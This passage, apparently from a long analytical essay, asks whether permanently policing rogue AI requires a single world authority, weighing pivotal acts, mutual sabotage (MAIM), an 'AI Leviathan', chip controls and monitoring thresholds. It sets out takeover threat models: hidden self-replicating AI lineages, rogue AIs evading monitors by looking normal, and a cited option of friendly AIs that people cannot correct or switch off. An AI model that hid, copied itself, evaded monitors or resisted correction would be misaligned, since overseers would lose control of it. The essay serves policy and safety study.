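The argument from coverage concerns careless governments, while Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers owners who might deliberately use AI to attack. Suppose researchers learn to make AIs obey orders, and AIs that can improve themselves spread from a few governments to many other owners. Any owner could then tell an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, and keep improving until it could defeat everyone else. Herd suggests it could do this underground or far from Earth. Such an AI is not rogue while its owner controls it, but everyone else would have about as much trouble finding and stopping it as they would a rogue AI.

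Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, even though all would do better if nobody did. Players who meet repeatedly can punish betrayal, but if the first attack is decisive, nobody is left to retaliate. He thinks a handful of governments could survive like this for a while but not forever, unless their AIs invent ways of cooperating that people haven't thought of. He notes that the world has survived a similar standoff over nuclear weapons, but so far with only nine participants.

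The number of owners matters because their risks also add up. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching a successful attack, nine owners have a 41% chance of getting through a century without one. With 900 owners, the chance of getting through a single year is also 41%.

For a fixed group of owners, Herd's conclusion depends on assuming that the yearly risk never falls towards zero. His main reason for pessimism is that the number of owners will grow. If the first few stopped anyone else from obtaining such AI and learned to inspect one another reliably, their risk might keep falling. Herd hopes for a joint effort of this kind. In a later comment on US policy in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he thought the government might work with China to slow the spread of advanced AI.

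### When would defenders have to strike first?

AI safety researchers use the term *pivotal act* for a decisive step that stops others from building dangerous AI. Herd's post quotes Eli Tyre's conditions for needing one. Powerful AIs must have a way of fighting that strongly favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and they must be able to develop and use it cheaply or secretly.

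Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, because incoming missiles are very hard to stop. But a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, so governments have limited how many states have one. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Such a weapon would meet both of Tyre's conditions, and governments could hardly ban its ingredients.

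If a weapon favoured intelligence, defenders would lose much of the benefit of having more computers, and a slightly cleverer rogue AI might beat a far larger number of loyal ones. A rogue lineage on a few stolen machines would be much less dangerous if material resources mattered more.

Tyre thinks the conditions are likely to hold because attackers can choose the kind of conflict that suits them. But an attacker has to find a weapon that decides the whole conflict, not just one part of it. German submarines sank many merchant ships in both world wars, yet Germany lost both.

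Buterin also doubts that the first attacker would win, since other strong AIs could build defences quickly. One of his more futuristic suggestions is a system that, as soon as someone discovers a new disease, automatically works out how to adjust people's immune systems to fight it.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, takes a view closer to Tyre's. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a human's.) He argues that even powerful, well-behaved AIs could fail to stop hostile ones because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs, and resources are limited. He doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would be enough. The options he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, or relying on friendly AIs that people can't correct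 or switch off.

One commenter on Herd's post saw a contradiction in claiming that the first attacker would win but that a pivotal act would be too difficult. If an attacker can win outright and stop anyone from building a rival AI, a well-meaning group with the same abilities can too. If nobody can stop rivals from appearing, the attacker can't stay in control either.

Herd accepted that the same abilities would make both possible. But he said a pivotal act could still be difficult and bloody, and decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so someone more ruthless might move first. After the discussion, he thought the first groups with such AI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

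The objection holds if the attacker wants to rule a living world, because it then has to do everything a protector would. It is weaker if the attacker doesn't care who survives. An AI that killed everyone with an engineered disease would face no new rivals from Earth, but a protector has to prevent rival AIs while keeping people alive and preferably free.

There is also some historical support for Herd's point about hesitation. Another commenter noted that the United States did not block the Soviet atomic programme, though doing so might have preserved its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. The same commenter added that a pivotal act would be illegal, because it would involve breaking into other countries' computers and perhaps hurting people.

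The belief that someone must move first is dangerous. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states might launch pre-emptive strikes just because they think a rival is making progress towards AGI. This could cause a disaster before anyone has built a dangerous AI. The forum post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the case for shutting down everyone else's projects by force is flawed, and that institutions harm themselves by endorsing it.

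### What counts as a singleton?

A successful pivotal act would leave someone able to decide who may build advanced AI. Whether this makes them a singleton depends on the definition. Bostrom requires a singleton to be secure from threats and to have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A single world authority, or singleton, need not look like a government. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. A singleton could also form if all advanced cultures came to share the same values, or if everyone adopted a moral code of favouring others who followed it. If enough people enforced such a code, even those who disliked it would find it in their interest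 to obey.

On this broad reading, the claim that permanent policing needs a singleton is close to true by definition. Bostrom says all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and getting every country to police AI is one such problem. If 200 governments cooperated reliably forever, their alliance could count as a singleton. The claim still rules out some possibilities, such as a world where each country's defences are so good that its neighbours' failures don't matter.

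The claim that permanent policing needs a singleton is much stronger, and much easier to doubt, if a singleton has to be a world government. The coverage argument shows that no important territory can have lax enforcement, and Bostrom's 2004 argument shows at most that restrained powers need protection from unrestrained competitors. A sufficiently stable alliance could meet both needs, so someone can accept the claim in its broad sense without accepting that policing needs a world government.

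Whoever polices rogue AI permanently has to find rogue lineages and act against them wherever they are, prevent territories from leaving the policing system, and keep that system in existence.

| Requirement | How it could work without a single authority | When it needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Sight everywhere | Countries share data and admit inspectors | When a country refuses inspection |
| Power to act everywhere | Each country removes lineages on its own territory | When a country can't or won't |
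| No exit | Every country chooses to stay | When one wants to leave |
| Self-preservation | Members keep renewing their support | When members or outsiders try to end the system |

If a body can override any country's refusal and no country can leave, it has the final say everywhere on policing AI. That makes it a *de facto singleton*, even if its members keep their own flags, taxes and armies. Inspection alone doesn't create a singleton, because inspectors who can look inside every data centre but can't switch anything off are only advisers. Nor does the power to act everywhere, if each country can veto action on its own territory. Bostrom noted that, in theory, one superpower could act as the singleton if it were dominant enough to impose controls on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency.

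The ban on exit also has to apply beyond Earth. By Bostrom's definition, a world government isn't a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. Policing Earth alone would likewise be incomplete, because a colony that rogue AIs could use as a base would be one more lax territory.

Self-preservation is the requirement most likely to turn a narrow authority into a full singleton. A body that controlled only AI would depend on governments for money and protection, and those governments could agree to abolish it. To be safe from them, it would need its own revenue and enough force to resist the world's strongest army. It would then have most of the powers that Bostrom attributes to a singleton, even if it used them only to police AI.

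## Could several independent powers do the job?

A body able to resist the world's strongest army would itself be dangerous, so many people would prefer to police rogue AI while power stays divided. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from deciding how the world develops. A world government could ban practices that almost nobody wants but that give their users an edge. Several powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors.

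Without any of these conditions, Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He thinks this happened when farming spread. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and humanity had no way to decide together whether to make the change.

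Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of such a future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

The true chance could be higher, because the conditions make choice possible without guaranteeing it. Someone who puts each of the three factors at 50% gets a bound of 12.5%. To lower the bound to 1% with the first two factors still at 50%, they would need to be 96% sure of a strong defensive advantage. These figures are illustrations, since Assadi recommends none. He also notes that the result should be lower if extinction or an AI takeover might come first.

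Policing rogue AI is a narrower task. Competition is only one way it can fail, since a careless world government could also let a rogue AI escape. Countries that compete freely in everything else might still police well if policing requires little sacrifice. Assadi's conditions are therefore more useful here as a list of possible arrangements than as an estimate of the odds.

### Coordination without a government

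Independent parties sometimes manage a shared problem by themselves. Assadi draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day. The fishers monitored and enforced this arrangement themselves.

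The fishers could easily see a boat in the wrong place, and when someone cheated, the others lost little more than some fish. A government that neglects to police rogue AI is much harder to spot, and its neighbours may be unable to recover from the consequences.

Even rational parties can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all, because each may have information it can't safely reveal. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Assadi suggests that *zero-knowledge proofs*, which are cryptographic methods for proving a statement without revealing anything else, might help. A country might one day use them to prove that its data centres run only approved models, without exposing the models.

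Parties may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly. The stronger country could then use its larger share to demand more. To deter this, countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement. A more speculative idea is "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement without further orders.

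Rivals who build something together have to trust that nobody has tampered with it. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers hid malicious behaviour in innocent-looking software for checking, as part of nuclear disarmament, whether an object was a real warhead. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes.

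Some futurists expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because AIs built like today's may not understand their own workings much better than we understand our brains.

Agreement is easier if people want the same things. Assadi thinks greater wealth could make fighting over resources less attractive, better evidence could settle factual disputes, and moral views could converge, but he is uncertain about all three. Policing rogue AI requires less convergence than most projects, because hardly any government wants a rogue AI to take over. Governments are more likely to disagree about how large the risk is and who should pay to reduce it.

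*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to study a related choice, whether to stop developing superintelligence. It finds that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under certain conditions, and points to signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising.

A much simpler game shows why that matters. Suppose two states can each race or stop, and each state that races has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its AI, which would ruin both states. If no loss of control occurs, a state that races alone wins, two that race have equal chances, and the winner gains as much as the loser loses. If a loss of control is less than nine times as bad as losing the race, each state does best by racing, whatever the other does. If it is more than ten times as bad, each does best by stopping. In between, each prefers to stop only if it is confident that the other has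 stopped too, so the outcome depends on verification.

### Defence strong enough to ignore the neighbours

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. The equivalent in policing would be defences so good that rogue lineages from other countries did no lasting harm.

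Two proposals from RAND researchers lean toward this approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to deter conflict over AI by making the systems that support AI more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Both mainly address rivalry between states, and a country that is safe from foreign attack might still have no defense against a disease designed by a rogue AI.

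The islanders' advantage was also temporary. They had built nothing that kept farmers out, and their advantage ended when other people's ships improved. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. He mentions that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would be an excellent defence, but this will not happen for tens of billions of years.

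A defensive advantage could even help rogue AIs. If whoever holds a data centre and its power supply can easily keep attackers out, a rogue AI that had seized both would be very hard to remove. The advantage would help people more than rogue AIs only while people held nearly all the territory and hardware.

### A coalition against defectors

Hendrycks suggested that AIs could do much of the policing. In his "AI Leviathan", many AIs with different goals and people who consent to take part would band together to stop any AI that tries to seize control. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people should hand power to a sovereign in exchange for order.

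Hendrycks based the idea on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Boehm argued that humans resist this pattern through a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which weaker members of a group band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Weapons help because they let a weak person defeat a strong one.

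Hendrycks thought such a coalition might be the best defence against an AI that is already malicious, but it works only while no agent is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose there are ten AIs. If the second largest has half the computing power of the largest, the third has a third, and so on, the largest has about 34% of the total, so the others combined are stronger. But if each AI has half the power of the next largest, the largest has slightly more than all the others combined, and adding more AIs in the same pattern would never change that.

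The coalition might also lack effective weapons, because advanced AIs may have few weaknesses. Unlike a human tyrant, who has only one body, a rogue AI with hidden copies can survive the loss of most of them.

Its members might also conspire against people. Hendrycks therefore wanted the AIs to need humans, perhaps through designs that made human wellbeing essential to their operation. He compared this to the way corals and the algae inside them depend on each other. He conceded that people have little to offer advanced AIs, and that evolutionary pressure might eventually eliminate such an artificial dependence.

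The argument from cumulative risk assumes that the defenders are loyal, so it leaves out the risk of conspiracy. But even a loyal Leviathan has to find a rogue lineage before it can use its superior strength. Members of a small human group can watch a would-be tyrant every day, while a few copies of an AI on stolen machines may go unnoticed.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

In 2025 Hendrycks and two co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed an arrangement that requires less trust. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

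Sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, then escalate to missile strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs fully automate AI research and design their own successors. The paper also recommends that states keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly by controlling who gets advanced AI chips. It suggests verifying where the chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

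Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because states would strike to stop a project, not to avenge an attack. They want it to hold "for some years", until states can move to something easier to verify, so by their account it is a temporary step toward permanent policing.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI work for deterrence to succeed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state might miss a breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only building an ordinary cloud-computing service. Counting chips and data centres is not enough, because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading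 American ones.

Sabotage might also only delay a project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restart from a saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted them. Delay alone may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, so its rivals might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of war.

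Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a project automating all its research would probably need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They don't think the trigger for action has to be precise, because the United States has never defined exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also argue that most of the dangers critics describe come from the race, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them.

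Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews this debate with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a superintelligent America to disempower it. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These estimates are his personal judgements. He adds that whether such a standoff could last for decades depends crucially on verification.

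A long standoff could also lead states to build AIs that seek power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states have more reason to build such systems when they need AI to prevail over a powerful rival. It concedes that states would train AIs to favour them anyway, and that deterrence would give researchers more time to solve safety problems.

Another drawback of MAIM for containing rogue AI is that it depends on data centres that foreign spies and saboteurs can get into. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists a limit on cybersecurity among the policies a MAIM supporter might favour. But weak security also makes it easier to steal a model, and perhaps for a rogue AI to copy itself out.

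Threats also add a risk of their own. If mutual sabotage had a 1 in 200 chance of starting a catastrophic war each year, the world would have only a 61% chance of avoiding such a war for a century, even if no AI ever escaped.

### Whom could threats deter?

Deterrence requires an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to respond this way. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may lose their effect. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask whom a state should punish when an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks it.

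Lack of territory is only one reason rogue AIs would be hard to deter. A threat works only if the target can avoid punishment by holding back, and defenders who intend to delete every rogue AI don't offer that choice. They could promise to store an AI that surrendered instead of deleting it, but each copy in a lineage may decide for itself, so one copy's surrender would not bind the others.

Defenders could instead try to convince an AI that an escape would fail, which strategists call *deterrence by denial*. A cautious AI might then never try. But to be convincing, defenders would need the same ability to detect and remove rogue AIs that ordinary policing requires. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends disciplined monitoring, response teams with resources already in place, and research on rogue AI conducted on computers with no outside connection. It also warns that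 developers train AIs on the methods defenders use to detect malicious behaviour.

States are easier to threaten than rogue AIs because they have cities, economies and leaders. Other powers could hold a state responsible for any rogue lineage that starts on its territory, giving it a reason to guard its data centres. But threats can only partly prevent carelessness. No government or company is known to have ordered the intrusions of 2026, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it disclosed the attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect attribution to become even harder because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods.

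### The nuclear comparison

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nine now have them and no world government restrains them. This is probably the best evidence that independent powers can live with a technology that could ruin them all. But 81 years is a short record. By the 3/n rule for trials with no failures, it rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 1% throughout, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would still have been 44%.

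*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares nuclear deterrence with a race to AGI. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, π the chance of success, D the damage it would suffer if the strike failed, and I the initial cost. A first strike is worthwhile only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D + I, so V must exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 1, a state with a 50% chance of success would need to gain more than 102. If the enemy's weapons are so well protected that the chance is only 1%, the gain would have to exceed 10,000, so waiting is much safer.

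In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is unsafe. The winner dominates completely, so the loser can't retaliate, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser is ruined too. The model may exaggerate what AGI could do. Delaney's review includes the counterargument that even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, because states can disconnect their command systems from outside networks. A few dozen surviving warheads could still deter a state that had won the race, but they would do little to deter a rogue AI lineage spread across other people's computers.

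Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including visible attacks, clear attribution and weapons that can't easily slip out of their owners' control. They judge that mutual sabotage of AI lacks four of the seven, and they are unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM should not have to meet the standards of retaliation, since it relies on stopping projects early. For policing, the physical differences between bombs and software matter more:

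| Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|
| Nine states have them | A few companies have the strongest models, but anyone can download an open-weight one |
| Each bomb needs scarce plutonium or enriched uranium | Training a leading model needs many advanced chips, but running a copy needs far fewer |
| Inspectors can measure the material and notice if some is missing | A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place |
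| A bomb can't make another bomb | A rogue AI may be able to copy itself |

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. MIRI proposes drawing red lines at chip manufacturing or at large concentrations of computing power, because these are easier to monitor than progress in research. Such red lines would delay some of the benefits of AI.

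This kind of control would probably weaken over time. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today, and that better algorithms halve that number each year. After ten years, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 100 chips. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb can't keep shrinking like this, because physics sets a minimum.

Nuclear controls have also had a more modest aim. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons, but it can't use force against them. North Korea built a bomb anyway, but deterrence still gave its neighbours some protection. If one state's failure lets loose a self-sustaining rogue AI lineage, other states can't rely on deterrence to contain it.

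### Would success create a singleton?

Unless their defences are overwhelming, defenders who police rogue AIs permanently must be able to see and act everywhere, leave the AIs no way to escape, and preserve themselves. Each arrangement meets some of these requirements better than others.

| Arrangement | What it provides | What it leaves open | De facto singleton if it worked perfectly? |
|---|---|---|---|
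| Strong coordination | Sight, if members accept inspection, and action by each member at home | Members that refuse to act, leave or stop paying | Yes, if no member could refuse or leave |
| Strong defensive advantage | Self-preservation for each power, and less need for the other three | Rogue AIs that become entrenched, and domains where attack is easier | No |
| AI Leviathan | Power to act against defectors | Hidden lineages, collusion, and a member stronger than the rest | Yes, if its reach were worldwide |
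| Mutual sabotage | Power to act against large foreign projects | Small lineages, and what happens after the first few years | Only if the powers enforced common rules |
| Chip control | Partial sight of hardware, and some power to withhold it | Models that need few chips, and states that make their own | Yes, if one body or alliance decided who could have chips everywhere |

There is no sharp line between coordination and world government. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, its loose first constitution, and he thinks a worldwide confederation would raise the same question. Countries could also build treaty bots, machines that enforce a policing agreement and that no country can switch off. These would blur the line further, because the machines would have final authority even though no government did.

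Mutual sabotage is different because it gives each power a veto over any project, so without common rules there would be no single decision-maker. If the powers negotiated rules and reliably enforced them together, their alliance would fit Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton.

Independent powers could police rogue AI perfectly and remain fully independent only if defenders had a strong advantage. A partial advantage would still reduce the authority an alliance needs, because careful countries could tolerate a lax neighbour for longer before they had to coerce it. But if their defences stopped improving, they would eventually have to make the neighbour comply or accept that policing would one day fail.

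## Would a single world authority end the risk?

A world authority that forced a careless country to police its rogue AIs would remove the largest risk in the earlier example of ten territories. But the authority would also have to survive, and its own risks would add up over time. A faction might capture it, its officials or AIs might revolt, its leaders might make a disastrous mistake, or it might decay until it could no longer do its job. If each of these four dangers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the authority in any year, it would have a 67% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 2% chance of lasting ten thousand.

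The authority could collapse without causing a catastrophe. Independent powers might take over the policing until someone set up a new authority. If this happened quickly, and only one collapse in ten let a catastrophic escape through, the world would have about a 96% chance of avoiding such an escape for a thousand years. If nobody could replace the authority, its collapse would be permanent, though such an authority might also be the hardest to bring down.

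### Why it might last

Bostrom suggested in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once it formed. Surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let it stop every internal challenge. It would also have no outside rival strong enough to conquer it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and would build all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and refer disputes to this AI. It would store copies of the AI's weights in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all. Because the enforcing AIs would keep learning, the power would also reload the original AI to check whether they had drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling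 up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

These checks address one source of internal failure, a gradual change in the enforcers' goals. They do less to prevent mistakes, because every copy of the original shares its blind spots. The original might also have to judge the loyalty of AIs far more capable than itself.

MacAskill thinks rulers could reach "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. But if each period carried the same 10% risk of losing power, the government would have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods (about 10,000 years) and a 12% chance of lasting twenty (about 10 million years). Its yearly risk would fall roughly in inverse proportion to its age, which is too slow to prevent eventual failure. If the risk instead halved with each period,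 from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

There may be threats that no authority could prevent. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) uses this possibility to question Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which requires the ability to prevent all threats to itself. The post defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eliminate any agency whatever it did, although the agency might delay it. Candidates include the heat death of the universe, after which nothing could process information, and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would spread at the speed of light. But the definition excludes anything an agency could bring about, so a rogue AI can't be such a threat, and a policing regime that lasted until heat death would have succeeded.

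### Growing old without rivals

Past states offer some evidence about decay. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. The study covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist at the university, said droughts and other outside shocks were often only triggers, whose effect depended on a society's internal dynamics.

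A risk that levels off above zero still makes eventual failure certain. A world authority might do better than these states because it would face no foreign conquest and would have tools that no premodern ruler had, but it would still face coups and natural disasters.

A single world authority might decay faster without rivals. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson notes that large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more entangled, until someone replaces them. Legal codes also grow more complex, and older companies grow more slowly. Industries with many competing firms keep improving, but innovation falls when a few firms dominate. Hanson leaves open which of these a world government would resemble, and whether keeping it simple and modular would prevent rot. An authority that polices AI would be hard to keep simple because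 it would have to keep changing its methods as rogue AIs changed theirs.

Hanson also worries about a very competent world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he considers "futarchy", his proposal for using betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. If the goal were to preserve the government for as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, the government might block every rival while cultural change shrank humanity comfortably towards extinction. Humanity could therefore die out even if such a government policed rogue AI perfectly.

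### A bad authority with no competitor

Bostrom listed the disadvantages of a singleton. The most serious is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake or invade it. Its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and reformers can point to better-run places abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. A good one, however, could guard against error by keeping a variety of societies within it.

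Bostrom also warned that some singletons would need costly extra layers of bureaucracy, and that creating one by force would be dangerous if its opponents were powerful. He added that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

Legal scholar Ilya Somin similarly argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving away. He also expects voters to understand even less about a world government than about national ones.

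In a 2008 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. This figure allows for the possibility that no world government forms. If there were a one in four chance that one formed, his estimate would imply a 20% chance that it became a lasting tyranny. He acknowledged that the estimate involved guesswork. He also feared that exaggerated worries about global disasters might be used to justify such a government.

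The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan asked whether this was inherent to totalitarianism or accidental. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. A world government would face no foreign armies, and technology might let a dictator's rule continue unchanged after his death. MacAskill imagines Stalin training AIs to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A future dictator who could design his subjects to support him might not need to watch them.

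In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue for adapting markets and democracy to the far future instead of inventing radically new institutions. They note that Marx correctly identified several harmful trends in early industrial society but did not foresee how liberal institutions would respond, for example by creating welfare states. They accept that democracy would need major changes, partly because AI voters could easily copy themselves.

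Their argument is a good reason to keep any policing authority answerable to voters. Voters could elect leaders who replace corrupt inspectors or relax needlessly harsh rules, but no election could undo a catastrophic escape.

### The price of watching everyone

The "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Bostrom proposed in a 2019 paper, is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

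Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon", a deliberately Orwellian name, to show what extreme prevention might involve. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI would analyse the recordings as they arrived. If something looked suspicious, an officer would watch the video and could question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

Bostrom acknowledged that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let a dominant ideology control every part of life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even an unused system would be dangerous because a later government could turn it on, a risk he called "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to approve each use. He also argued that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He did not say whether the benefits outweighed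 the dangers.

Policing rogue AI might need less intrusion, since defenders could watch data centres instead of people. Limiting intrusion would be harder if capable models could run on home computers, or if defenders had to look for people secretly helping a rogue AI.

Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. Ye Wenjie, the effect's namesake, is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If surveillance stopped nine out of ten plots but oppression produced ten times as many plotters, as many plots would succeed as before. A novel can't show how strong this effect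 is, but the possibility is a reason to count the reaction to policing among its harms.

Ćirković recommends mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, and working to deradicalise people. He also lists earlier critics, including Hobson and Corry, who asked in 2023 whether "existential security" would safeguard humanity or globalise power. He thinks they partly misunderstood Bostrom, whose proposed measures become more drastic only as the threat grows.

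The forum post *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The first point is less reassuring about rogue AI, which might escape without anyone wanting it to. Halting that advance also wouldn't remove the risk from existing models.

### False alarms

Defenders also have to decide how suspicious an AI must look before they stop it. Suppose the world has 100 million harmless AI systems and 100 rogue ones, and a monitor gives each a suspicion score. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the average rogue system scores five standard deviations above the average harmless one. This would be a very good monitor, but the two curves would still overlap slightly.

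| Rogue systems missed | Harmless systems flagged | False alarms for each rogue system found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | about 110 |
| 1% | 375,000 | about 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 million | about 28,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 million | about 100,000 |

False alarms outnumber real ones because harmless systems are a million times more common than rogue ones. False alarms would increase if rogue AIs learned to look more normal. If the gap between the two groups' averages shrank from five standard deviations to four, defenders would have to flag about 18 million harmless systems to miss only 0.1% of rogue ones.

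Bostrom considered a similar trade-off for people. One extreme policy would imprison anyone who seemed more than 1% likely to try to destroy a city. He thought that after losing a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Pausing software is much milder than jailing people, and owners could get their software back after an inspection. Even so, some flagged systems might be running hospitals or power grids. Owners who expected mistaken shutdowns would also have a reason to hide their systems, which would make rogue ones harder to find.

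A second, independent test that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless systems would cut 2.8 million false alarms to 28,000. But if it also missed 0.1% of rogue systems, the two tests together would miss about 0.2%.

Independent countries could compare the results of strict and lenient rules. A world authority that imposed one threshold everywhere could not make this comparison, so it might do better to let regions try different thresholds where the danger was low enough.

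### When would the gamble pay off?

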